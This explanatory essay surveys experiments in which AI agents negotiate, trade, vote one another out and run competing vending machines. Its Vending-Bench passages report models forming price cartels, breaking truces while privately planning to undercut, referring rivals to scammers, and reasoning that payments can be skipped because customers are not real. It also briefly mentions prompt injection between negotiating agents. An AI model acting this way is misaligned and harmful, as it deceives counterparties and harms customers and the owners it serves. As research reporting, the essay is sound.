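The weaker negotiator could also be a person. *PieArena* (2026) has language models negotiate with one another in business-school cases and reports that the best perform at the level of MBA students. It draws on over 25,000 negotiations by agents and 167 sessions with people at a business school.

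### Losing without noticing

Project Deal's participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, and Anthropic asked them to rank the results without telling them which model had produced which. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's. If the model made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

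People with the weaker agent got worse prices and showed no clear sign of noticing, although a survey of 28 people could easily miss a moderate difference. If customers in larger markets also can't tell that they are getting worse prices, they will have less reason to switch, which would slow any takeover by the better agent.

People may have been hard to impress partly because their agents had so little information about what they wanted. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed up with a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for something better. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent tried to predict the ranking. It put pairs of books in the same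 order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

For a typical pair of these books, an agent that swapped one for the other because it ranked it higher would therefore leave its owner with the less wanted book in 39% of cases. Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because of what they didn't know about their owners. Idealised games usually assume that players know their own payoffs. An agent that guesses its owner's payoffs wrongly can succeed in every negotiation and still get a book its owner wants less, and better negotiating won't correct the guess.

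Even clear instructions do not guarantee that an agent will get the deal its owner wants. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount but committed its owner to pay $900.

### Tough and friendly negotiators

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, but it made little difference. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect of the instructions was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions to how well agents negotiated.

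Instructions can still matter when every agent runs on the same model. MIT researchers organised a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The entrants had several days to test and refine their prompts for the final round, whereas participants in Project Deal gave their instructions in one short interview. The results below come from *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 120,000 of the competition's negotiations. MIT Sloan reports that the later version, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers more than 180,000.

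Each agent negotiated with every other agent. One task was to agree on the price of a chair, where anything the buyer saves the seller loses. The other two, a tenancy and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares mostly about rent might accept a longer lease in return for lower rent. The organisers judged agents on how much they won, how much the two sides gained together, the impression they left on the other side, and how quickly they reached a deal.

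Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model score each prompt for warmth, meaning how friendly and sympathetic it told the agent to be. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in every kind of task. In the tasks with several issues, they also earned more points overall. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents got less than cold ones, while dominant agents got more.

A ruthless agent can therefore get the larger share of most of its deals and still do badly overall, because it reaches fewer of them. Suppose two agents split 100 points if they reach a deal and get nothing if they don't. A warm agent that reaches a deal 90% of the time and gets 45 points from each averages 40.5 points per negotiation. A ruthless agent that gets 60 points per deal but reaches one only 60% of the time averages 36. It would need to reach a deal more than 67.5% of the time to do better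 than the warm agent. The permanent defectors in the prisoner's dilemma tournament had a similar problem.

Friendliness may work on AI agents because language models learn from human conversation, and they seem to judge negotiators somewhat as people do. People took part in 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their ratings of the experience correlated moderately with those given by AI agents (0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The results don't prove that warmth itself caused the extra deals, because people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways.

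The winning agent combined a conventional method of preparing for negotiations with techniques specific to AI. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one such technique, chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out its reasoning before it replies. A language model bases each new word on the text so far, so if it first writes down the worst price it can accept and its guess at the other side's limit, it can use both when it makes an offer.

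The researchers also discuss prompt injection, in which one agent's message contains text that the other agent mistakes for instructions. In game-theoretic terms, this is a move that the game doesn't include, and an agent that can use it to dictate what its opponent accepts doesn't need to bargain well.

Luck matters a lot in any single negotiation. When Vaccaro and colleagues simulated the competition, each agent typically needed 100 to 200 negotiations before the same prompt won at least 95% of the time. An owner who watched an agent negotiate five deals would learn little about where it ranked.

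### What agents do with full information

Game theorists often assume that players know one another's payoffs. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI agents have this knowledge. They told agents either how the others ranked the goods or exactly how much the others valued them, and kept everything else the same. In most of the experiments, both sides ran on the same model, and every agent had instructions to maximise its own gain.

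In the first experiment, two agents traded units of two goods. Say A has two units of X and one of Y, while B has one unit of X and two of Y. A values each X at 40 and each Y at 60, and B values each X at 90 and each Y at 10. Here are two of the trades they could make:

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives two X for two Y | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| A gives one X for two Y | 80 | 70 | 150 |

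If A knows only that B prefers X, it can't tell whether B would accept the second trade. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain 70 from the second trade, so it may insist on that trade. The second trade doubles A's gain but reduces the total gain by a quarter.

The second experiment was an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading at most one unit. All six named one price each, at the same time, and could not revise it. A fixed rule then matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

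The table shows how much of the largest possible total gain the agents achieved:

| Experiment | Model on both sides | Knowing only rankings | Knowing exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
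| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

In the trading experiment, giving agents exact values helped the models that had done poorly with only rankings. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best trades from rankings alone, and mostly used the exact values to demand more. For example, when the second agent had more to gain from pushing for an unequal trade, GPT-6 Sol made 1.5 counteroffers per negotiation that asked for one, instead of 0.63. The agent that pushed gained 11 percentage points of the possible total, and the other lost more than 22.

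Exact values helped more when the task was harder. With ten goods instead of two, they improved the results of nine of the ten models tested and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gain rose from 64% to 80%.

The auction results were worse because buyers and sellers both pushed for a better price at the same time. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and the only buyer values the good at 80. A buyer that knows the seller's cost may bid 45, since the seller would still profit, and a seller that knows the buyer's value may ask for 75 for the same reason. The bid is below the ask, so they don't trade and both miss out on a profit. Erdogan and colleagues found that the matching rule nearly always paired the right buyers with the right sellers. The trades failed because sellers asked for too much and buyers offered too little.

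Perfect reasoning alone wouldn't solve this, because both sides naming the same price is a Nash equilibrium at any price from 40 to 80. As in repeated games, players with complete information still can't tell which equilibrium to expect. An idealised model avoids this problem by assuming that they can also predict each other. Real agents given only one part of this ideal can end up further from the efficient result than they were before.

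Erdogan and colleagues also tested six pairings of different models in the auction, and exact values again reduced the total gain in all of them, by 5 to 15 percentage points. These figures combine both sides' gains, so they don't show whether the stronger model in each pair took more from the weaker one. The models ran with low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have changed their bids.

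### The advantage of moving first

In the third experiment, a seller and a buyer took turns bargaining over the price of one item, and the agent sending the last message could only accept or reject. With only two messages allowed, this is an ultimatum game with a single offer. By backward induction, the second agent should accept even a tiny gain, so a first agent that knows the worst price the other could accept without losing out should demand nearly all of the gain from the trade.

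With six messages, the agent that starts also makes the last offer, in the fifth message. Backward induction therefore predicts the same lopsided result. This is how the gain was divided in the negotiations that ended in a deal:

| Model on both sides | Messages | What both agents know | Seller's share if it starts | Seller's share if the buyer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | That a deal could benefit both | 69% | 27% |
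| GPT-5.1 | 2 | Both sides' exact values | 97% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | Both sides' exact values | 75% | 33% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | Both sides' exact values | 99% | 17% |

The theory predicts GPT-5.1's behaviour almost perfectly when there is only one offer, but much less well when up to six messages are allowed, somewhat as it did for people in the centipede game. Several other models moved further from the prediction. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal from 0, if one side gets all the gain, to 1, if both sides share it equally. When the limit rose from two messages to six, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.92 and GPT-6 Sol's from 0.06 to 0.83. Grok 4.7, however, kept most of its advantage from moving first.

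GPT-5.1 also used its last offer as a threat when it knew the other side's limit. When it knew the exact values, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations reached a final offer, and in 13 of those it demanded more than in its previous offer. When it knew only that a deal was possible, 5 of 30 reached a final offer, and it raised its demand in 2 of those.

Full information prevented some failed negotiations, as Fearon's account of hidden strength predicts. With four messages, GPT-5.1 reached a deal 93% of the time when it knew the exact values and 70% when it didn't. With six messages, full information raised Grok 4.7's rate from 80% to 100%.

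Exact information about the other side also prevented some mistakes. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 180 negotiations, and the experiment's safeguards blocked the deals. In 11 of these cases, the model recommended rejecting the offer in the explanation it wrote alongside its move.

### How large the advantages were, and whether they could grow

We can compare these advantages by applying them all to one imaginary sale. The seller would accept as little as $15 and the buyer would pay up to $25, so they have $10 to divide, and evenly matched agents agree on $20.

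| Source of the advantage | Favoured side's share of the $10 |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 2% on the price, as in the retail negotiations | 54% |
| Opus instead of Haiku, as in Project Deal | 75–77% |
| Making the only offer and knowing the other's limit, as with GPT-5.1 | 97% or more |

The figures in the second and third rows depend on how much money there is to divide. With $20 instead of $10, the Opus agent's share would be about 63%. The advantage of moving first was larger than the advantage in either row, and it didn't come from ability, since both agents ran on the same model. An agent might gain more from a marketplace that lets it make the last offer than from an upgrade to a better model.

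None of these experiments let a winner use its gains to become stronger. Anthropic assigned the models in Project Deal and paid participants their adjusted budgets in gift cards afterwards, so nobody could spend a profit on a better agent. The MIT contestants couldn't change their prompts during the final round. In the experiments on information, each market had its own goods and values, and nothing carried over to the next. Anthropic asks whether better agents would compound existing inequalities, but nobody can tell from its data.

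A rough calculation with two hypothetical dealers in second-hand goods shows what reinvestment might do. The first uses Haiku, buys and resells at $20, and breaks even. The second uses Opus, so it buys at $17.55 and resells at $22.68. If the second dealer puts all its money into goods each round, its capital grows by 29% per round and is 13 times as large after ten rounds. If it gained only 2% per round, its capital would be 22% larger after ten rounds.

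A growing dealer in the real Project Deal market would quickly run out of bargains, because all the deals there came to about $4,000. Its customers could also switch to Opus, which would remove nearly all of its advantage on price. That advantage would last only if they kept using the weaker model, perhaps because they hadn't noticed that they were getting worse prices.

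## Experiments in which groups of AI agents competed

When more than two agents compete, the weaker ones can join forces against the strongest, and the strongest can turn its rivals against one another. Researchers have given language models the chance to do both in a voting game and a simulated market. In another experiment, agents competed for the same scarce resource.

### An elimination game

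*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game for language models based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven randomly chosen models play under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private conversation, makes a speech to the whole group and votes to eliminate someone. The last two players each make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player therefore has to eliminate opponents without antagonising them.

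Murphy analysed 999 games among 49 models and estimated each model's skill. A player's chance of winning is its own skill divided by the total skill of all seven players, which is the contest function with an exponent of 1. The three highest-ranked models were all from OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with a skill of 5.64, GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86.

If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are in the same game, GPT-5.5 is therefore 1.8 times as likely to win it. In a contest between only those two, Murphy expects GPT-5.5 to win 64% of the time. Its chance in a full game depends on the other six players:

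| GPT-5.5's opponents | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| The six lowest-ranked models | 83% |
| Six models with a skill of 1 | 48% |
| The six models ranked just below it | 28% |
| Six models as good as itself | 14% |

GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, which is three times what chance would give it. There is a 99.8% probability that it is better than the runner-up. But in a knockout contest among 343 agents, where the winner of each seven-player game advances, an agent has to win three games in a row. At 45% per game, GPT-5.5 would win the contest about 9% of the time, even if its opponents didn't get tougher.

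The skill numbers come from the wins, so we can't use them to work out how much better a model has to be at persuasion or planning to double its chances of winning.

### Why the others didn't stop the leader

Any four players can eliminate a fifth in the first round, and they give up nothing by voting. GPT-5.5 did very well even though these rules seem ideal for a coalition against the strongest player. The most likely reason is that its opponents didn't know which player it was. The labels were anonymous and every game started afresh, so the players could judge one another only by what they said. A persuasive speech may show that a player is dangerous, but it also gives the others a reason to keep that player in.

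In a sample game that Murphy reproduces, two players agreed in the first round to vote against whoever gave the weakest speech. Such a rule protects strong players, and it doesn't account for the advantage of facing a weak opponent in the final.

A small coalition formed in the same game. By the third round, player A had agreed with both player B and player C that they wouldn't vote against each other. Player D pointed out that A and B were using the same phrases and accused them of coordinating. A, B and C then all voted against D. When only those three were left, A voted against C despite their agreement, and B beat A in the final. The coalition wasn't self-enforcing, since only one member could win.

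GPT-5.5 may also have benefited from voters who favoured models from their own company. Murphy looked at final votes in games where the two finalists came from different companies. A voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to choose a finalist built by the voter's own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was clearest among OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. The estimates for Google, xAI and Anthropic were 10.4, 7.5 and 3.7 points, but each of these could be due to chance.

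The agents couldn't tell from the labels which company had built each model, so deliberate loyalty seems unlikely. Models trained by the same company may find the same arguments convincing. The effect can still resemble a voting bloc. Suppose an OpenAI finalist would otherwise have an even chance in the final, and three of the five voters are also OpenAI models. If each of those three is 15.7 percentage points more likely to vote for it, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%.

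OpenAI built the three top-ranked models, so part of their lead may come from voters favouring them. Murphy accepts that this is a problem for the skill model, which assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on its opponents.

### A simulated market with three sellers

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, runs a simulated market called Vending-Bench Arena. It is based on a single-player test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent must order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

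The agents have a strong reason to beat each other, because after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating", according to their prompt, which is quoted in *Andon Labs*, a wiki page about the company.

TechFeed gives the final balances for a round in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports how many truces each model broke, counted over all the runs:

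| Model | Final balance | Share of the total | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | about $7,400 | 42% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | about $7,000 | 40% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | about $3,200 | 18% | 1 |

The winner finished only about 6% ahead of the runner-up. Even Kimi K3 ended with more than six times the $500 that an agent normally starts with. Competition was expensive for Opus 5, which averages $11,182 when it runs a machine alone, according to TechFeed. (TechRepublic attributes that figure to the competition, but it doesn't fit the Arena balances.)

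### Price agreements and how they broke down

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how the July round's price war began. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody should sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

A one-cent cut matters because, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option. Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles a day in total. At $2.15, each agent sells 100 and makes $65. If one charges $2.14 and has enough stock, it can sell all 300 and make $192. But if the others respond the next day by permanently cutting their prices to $1.50, nobody makes a profit from then on. Cheating therefore makes more money only if the agreement would otherwise have lasted less than three days. Over a year, each agent should keep to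 the agreement, as long as it expects the others to do so.

The agents in the Arena didn't reach that kind of trust. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then matched its price cut, and Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 suggested that each agent sell different products. It rejected a further price floor on the grounds that this might break American competition law. Later it offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable product. It also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it.

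Opus 5 didn't win the round, even though it broke agreements so often and ignored customers' complaints. TechRepublic reports that it paid $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while Sol, the winner, paid $655. If both received similar complaints, Opus 5 saved about $108 per run, much less than the $400 it lost by.

The cheaters and their victims were different in earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 began by recruiting its three rivals into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*. Inc. identifies the rivals as Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A later model, Opus 4.8, raised its main drink prices by about 34% under one such agreement. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed prices.

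Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five runs in which Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 competed. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Yet Fable 5 finished behind both. An agent that stays out of a cartel can do well because the members' high prices send it the customers who want a bargain.

In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten if both models were equally likely to collude. Behaviour can also change from one version of a model to the next. GPT-5.5 refused every price agreement, while GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one in order to break it.

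### Did the best seller drive the others out?

None of these accounts reports a winner putting a rival out of business, although some agents tried to weaken or control a rival. When rivals asked Opus 4.6 for good suppliers, it gave them scammers' contact details. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to, and offered its rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

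Other suppliers were available in the Arena, though, so an agent that refused the discount could keep buying elsewhere.

It is also hard to say which seller was the strongest. Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and to its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which negotiated supplier prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also wired roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. Fable 5 finished last, behind Opus 4.8, even though it set a record on Blueprint-Bench, another of Andon Labs' tests.

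The older CompeteAI experiment (2023) gives more support to the idea that one seller can keep pulling further ahead. Language models ran simulated restaurants, and early success attracted more customers, which is the same feedback that produces lock-in. This feedback is weaker in the Arena, where a popular machine loses its customers as soon as the one next to it charges less.

### Too many agents for one resource

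Some resources, such as a wireless channel shared by the machines in a hospital ward, fail for everyone if too many agents use them at once. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies this problem with seven small language models, the largest with 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

In each round, every agent either tries to use a resource with room for C agents or holds back. If C or fewer try, those who tried gain a point and those who held back lose one. If more than C try, the resource is overloaded and the scoring reverses.

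Each model sees how many agents tried in recent rounds and forecasts the next number. A separate program turns this forecast into a probability *f* that there will be room. The agent then tries with probability

*p* · *f* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *f*)

where *p* measures how far it follows the forecast. If *f* is 10%, an agent with *p* = 1 tries 10% of the time and one with *p* = 0 tries 90% of the time. At *p* = 1/2, the forecast makes no difference and the agent tries half the time.

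Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, identical agents acted independently. The more sophisticated populations had different models, agents that adjusted *p* by trial and error, or both. In one of these, agents also formed groups with others whose *p* was similar. The best population depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, C/7. Below about 0.5, the simplest population caused the fewest overloads. Above about 0.6, the most sophisticated ones caused almost none.

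We can reproduce most of this pattern without any language models. Johnson's simplest agents each try with probability C/7, so their average demand always equals the capacity. The others don't know the capacity. In the group-forming population, about three or four agents tried at a time even when there was room for more. If we replace these agents with fair coins, we get:

| Capacity C | C/7 | Overloads if each agent tries with probability C/7 | Overloads if each agent flips a fair coin |
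|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

The coins do worse than the simplest agents up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 upwards, switching at a ratio of about 0.5. At a capacity of 1, Johnson's group-forming agents overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the coins' 94%. The simplest agents probably did best under scarcity because their settings contained the one fact the others needed. Johnson suggests that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, but telling the cars how many stations there are might work better.

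Johnson cites an experiment by Mori and colleagues that gives more direct evidence for the claim in the paper's title. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game and did worse than the much smaller models.

With 15 agents, forming groups by itself reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when the ratio was 0.40 and increased them by 8.9 points when it was 0.67. Johnson's explanation is that when seven agents all move together, demand can swing between zero and seven. Such large swings are rarer if the agents split into two opposing groups of three and a loner. When there is plenty of room, though, the groups keep the agents from using all of it.

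### How some agents won while the group failed

At a capacity of 1, the group-forming agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of them. The formula explains why. If the forecast gives a 10% chance of room, the followers mostly hold back. Three agents that do the opposite of the forecast each try 90% of the time, so at least two of them try in 97% of rounds. Those that try overload the resource and lose a point each, while the followers that stay away gain a point each.

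An agent that always held back would win every overloaded round, an even better record than the followers had, so "winning" here mostly means avoiding a failed attempt. A hospital monitor that scored this well might rarely get an alert through.

Johnson set each agent's initial *p* by hand and gave the highest values to the three agents that ran on GPT-2 models. Those settings made them the followers, and they won without being more capable than the other agents. Their success therefore isn't evidence about whether a better model would dominate a worse one.

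### How much depends on the rules

Agent Island always has exactly one winner, even if all seven players are equally good, and the other six get nothing. In Vending-Bench Arena, an agent that finishes second keeps its money, and the top two sellers were 6% apart. The rules explain much of this difference in outcomes. Murphy notes that the models received no explicit reward for winning and might play differently if more were at stake.

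The market also had no enforcement. TechRepublic reports that every complaint to the management got the same automatic reply and led to no action. If agents had been fined for breaking a truce, Sol's one-cent price cut might not have been worth making. The prompt also encouraged ruthlessness by telling agents that the less profitable ones would be shut down.

The agents often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. It also ruled out price-fixing as wrong "even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, argues that bad behaviour in a simulation could carry over to real businesses, because nobody has established whether models can reliably tell the two apart. Equally, an agent that recognises it is playing a game may take risks that it would avoid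 elsewhere.

Even a technical setting can change how agents rank. In the single-player test, Opus 4.8 did much better at its "high" level of reasoning than at "max". At "max" it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory and forced it to condense its notes more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost information as a result. In an idealised game, extra reasoning uses no resources, but here it seems to have used up memory that the agent needed to run the business.

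The short horizon matters most for whether a leader would try to eliminate a rival. Suppose a price war costs the leader $20 a day and bankrupts the rival after 60 days, and the leader then earns an extra $10 a day. The war costs $1,200, which takes another 120 days to earn back. In a simulated year, the leader gains only if it starts the war in roughly the first half. With no end date, the leader could start the war at any time and still come out ahead, provided no new seller replaced the rival.
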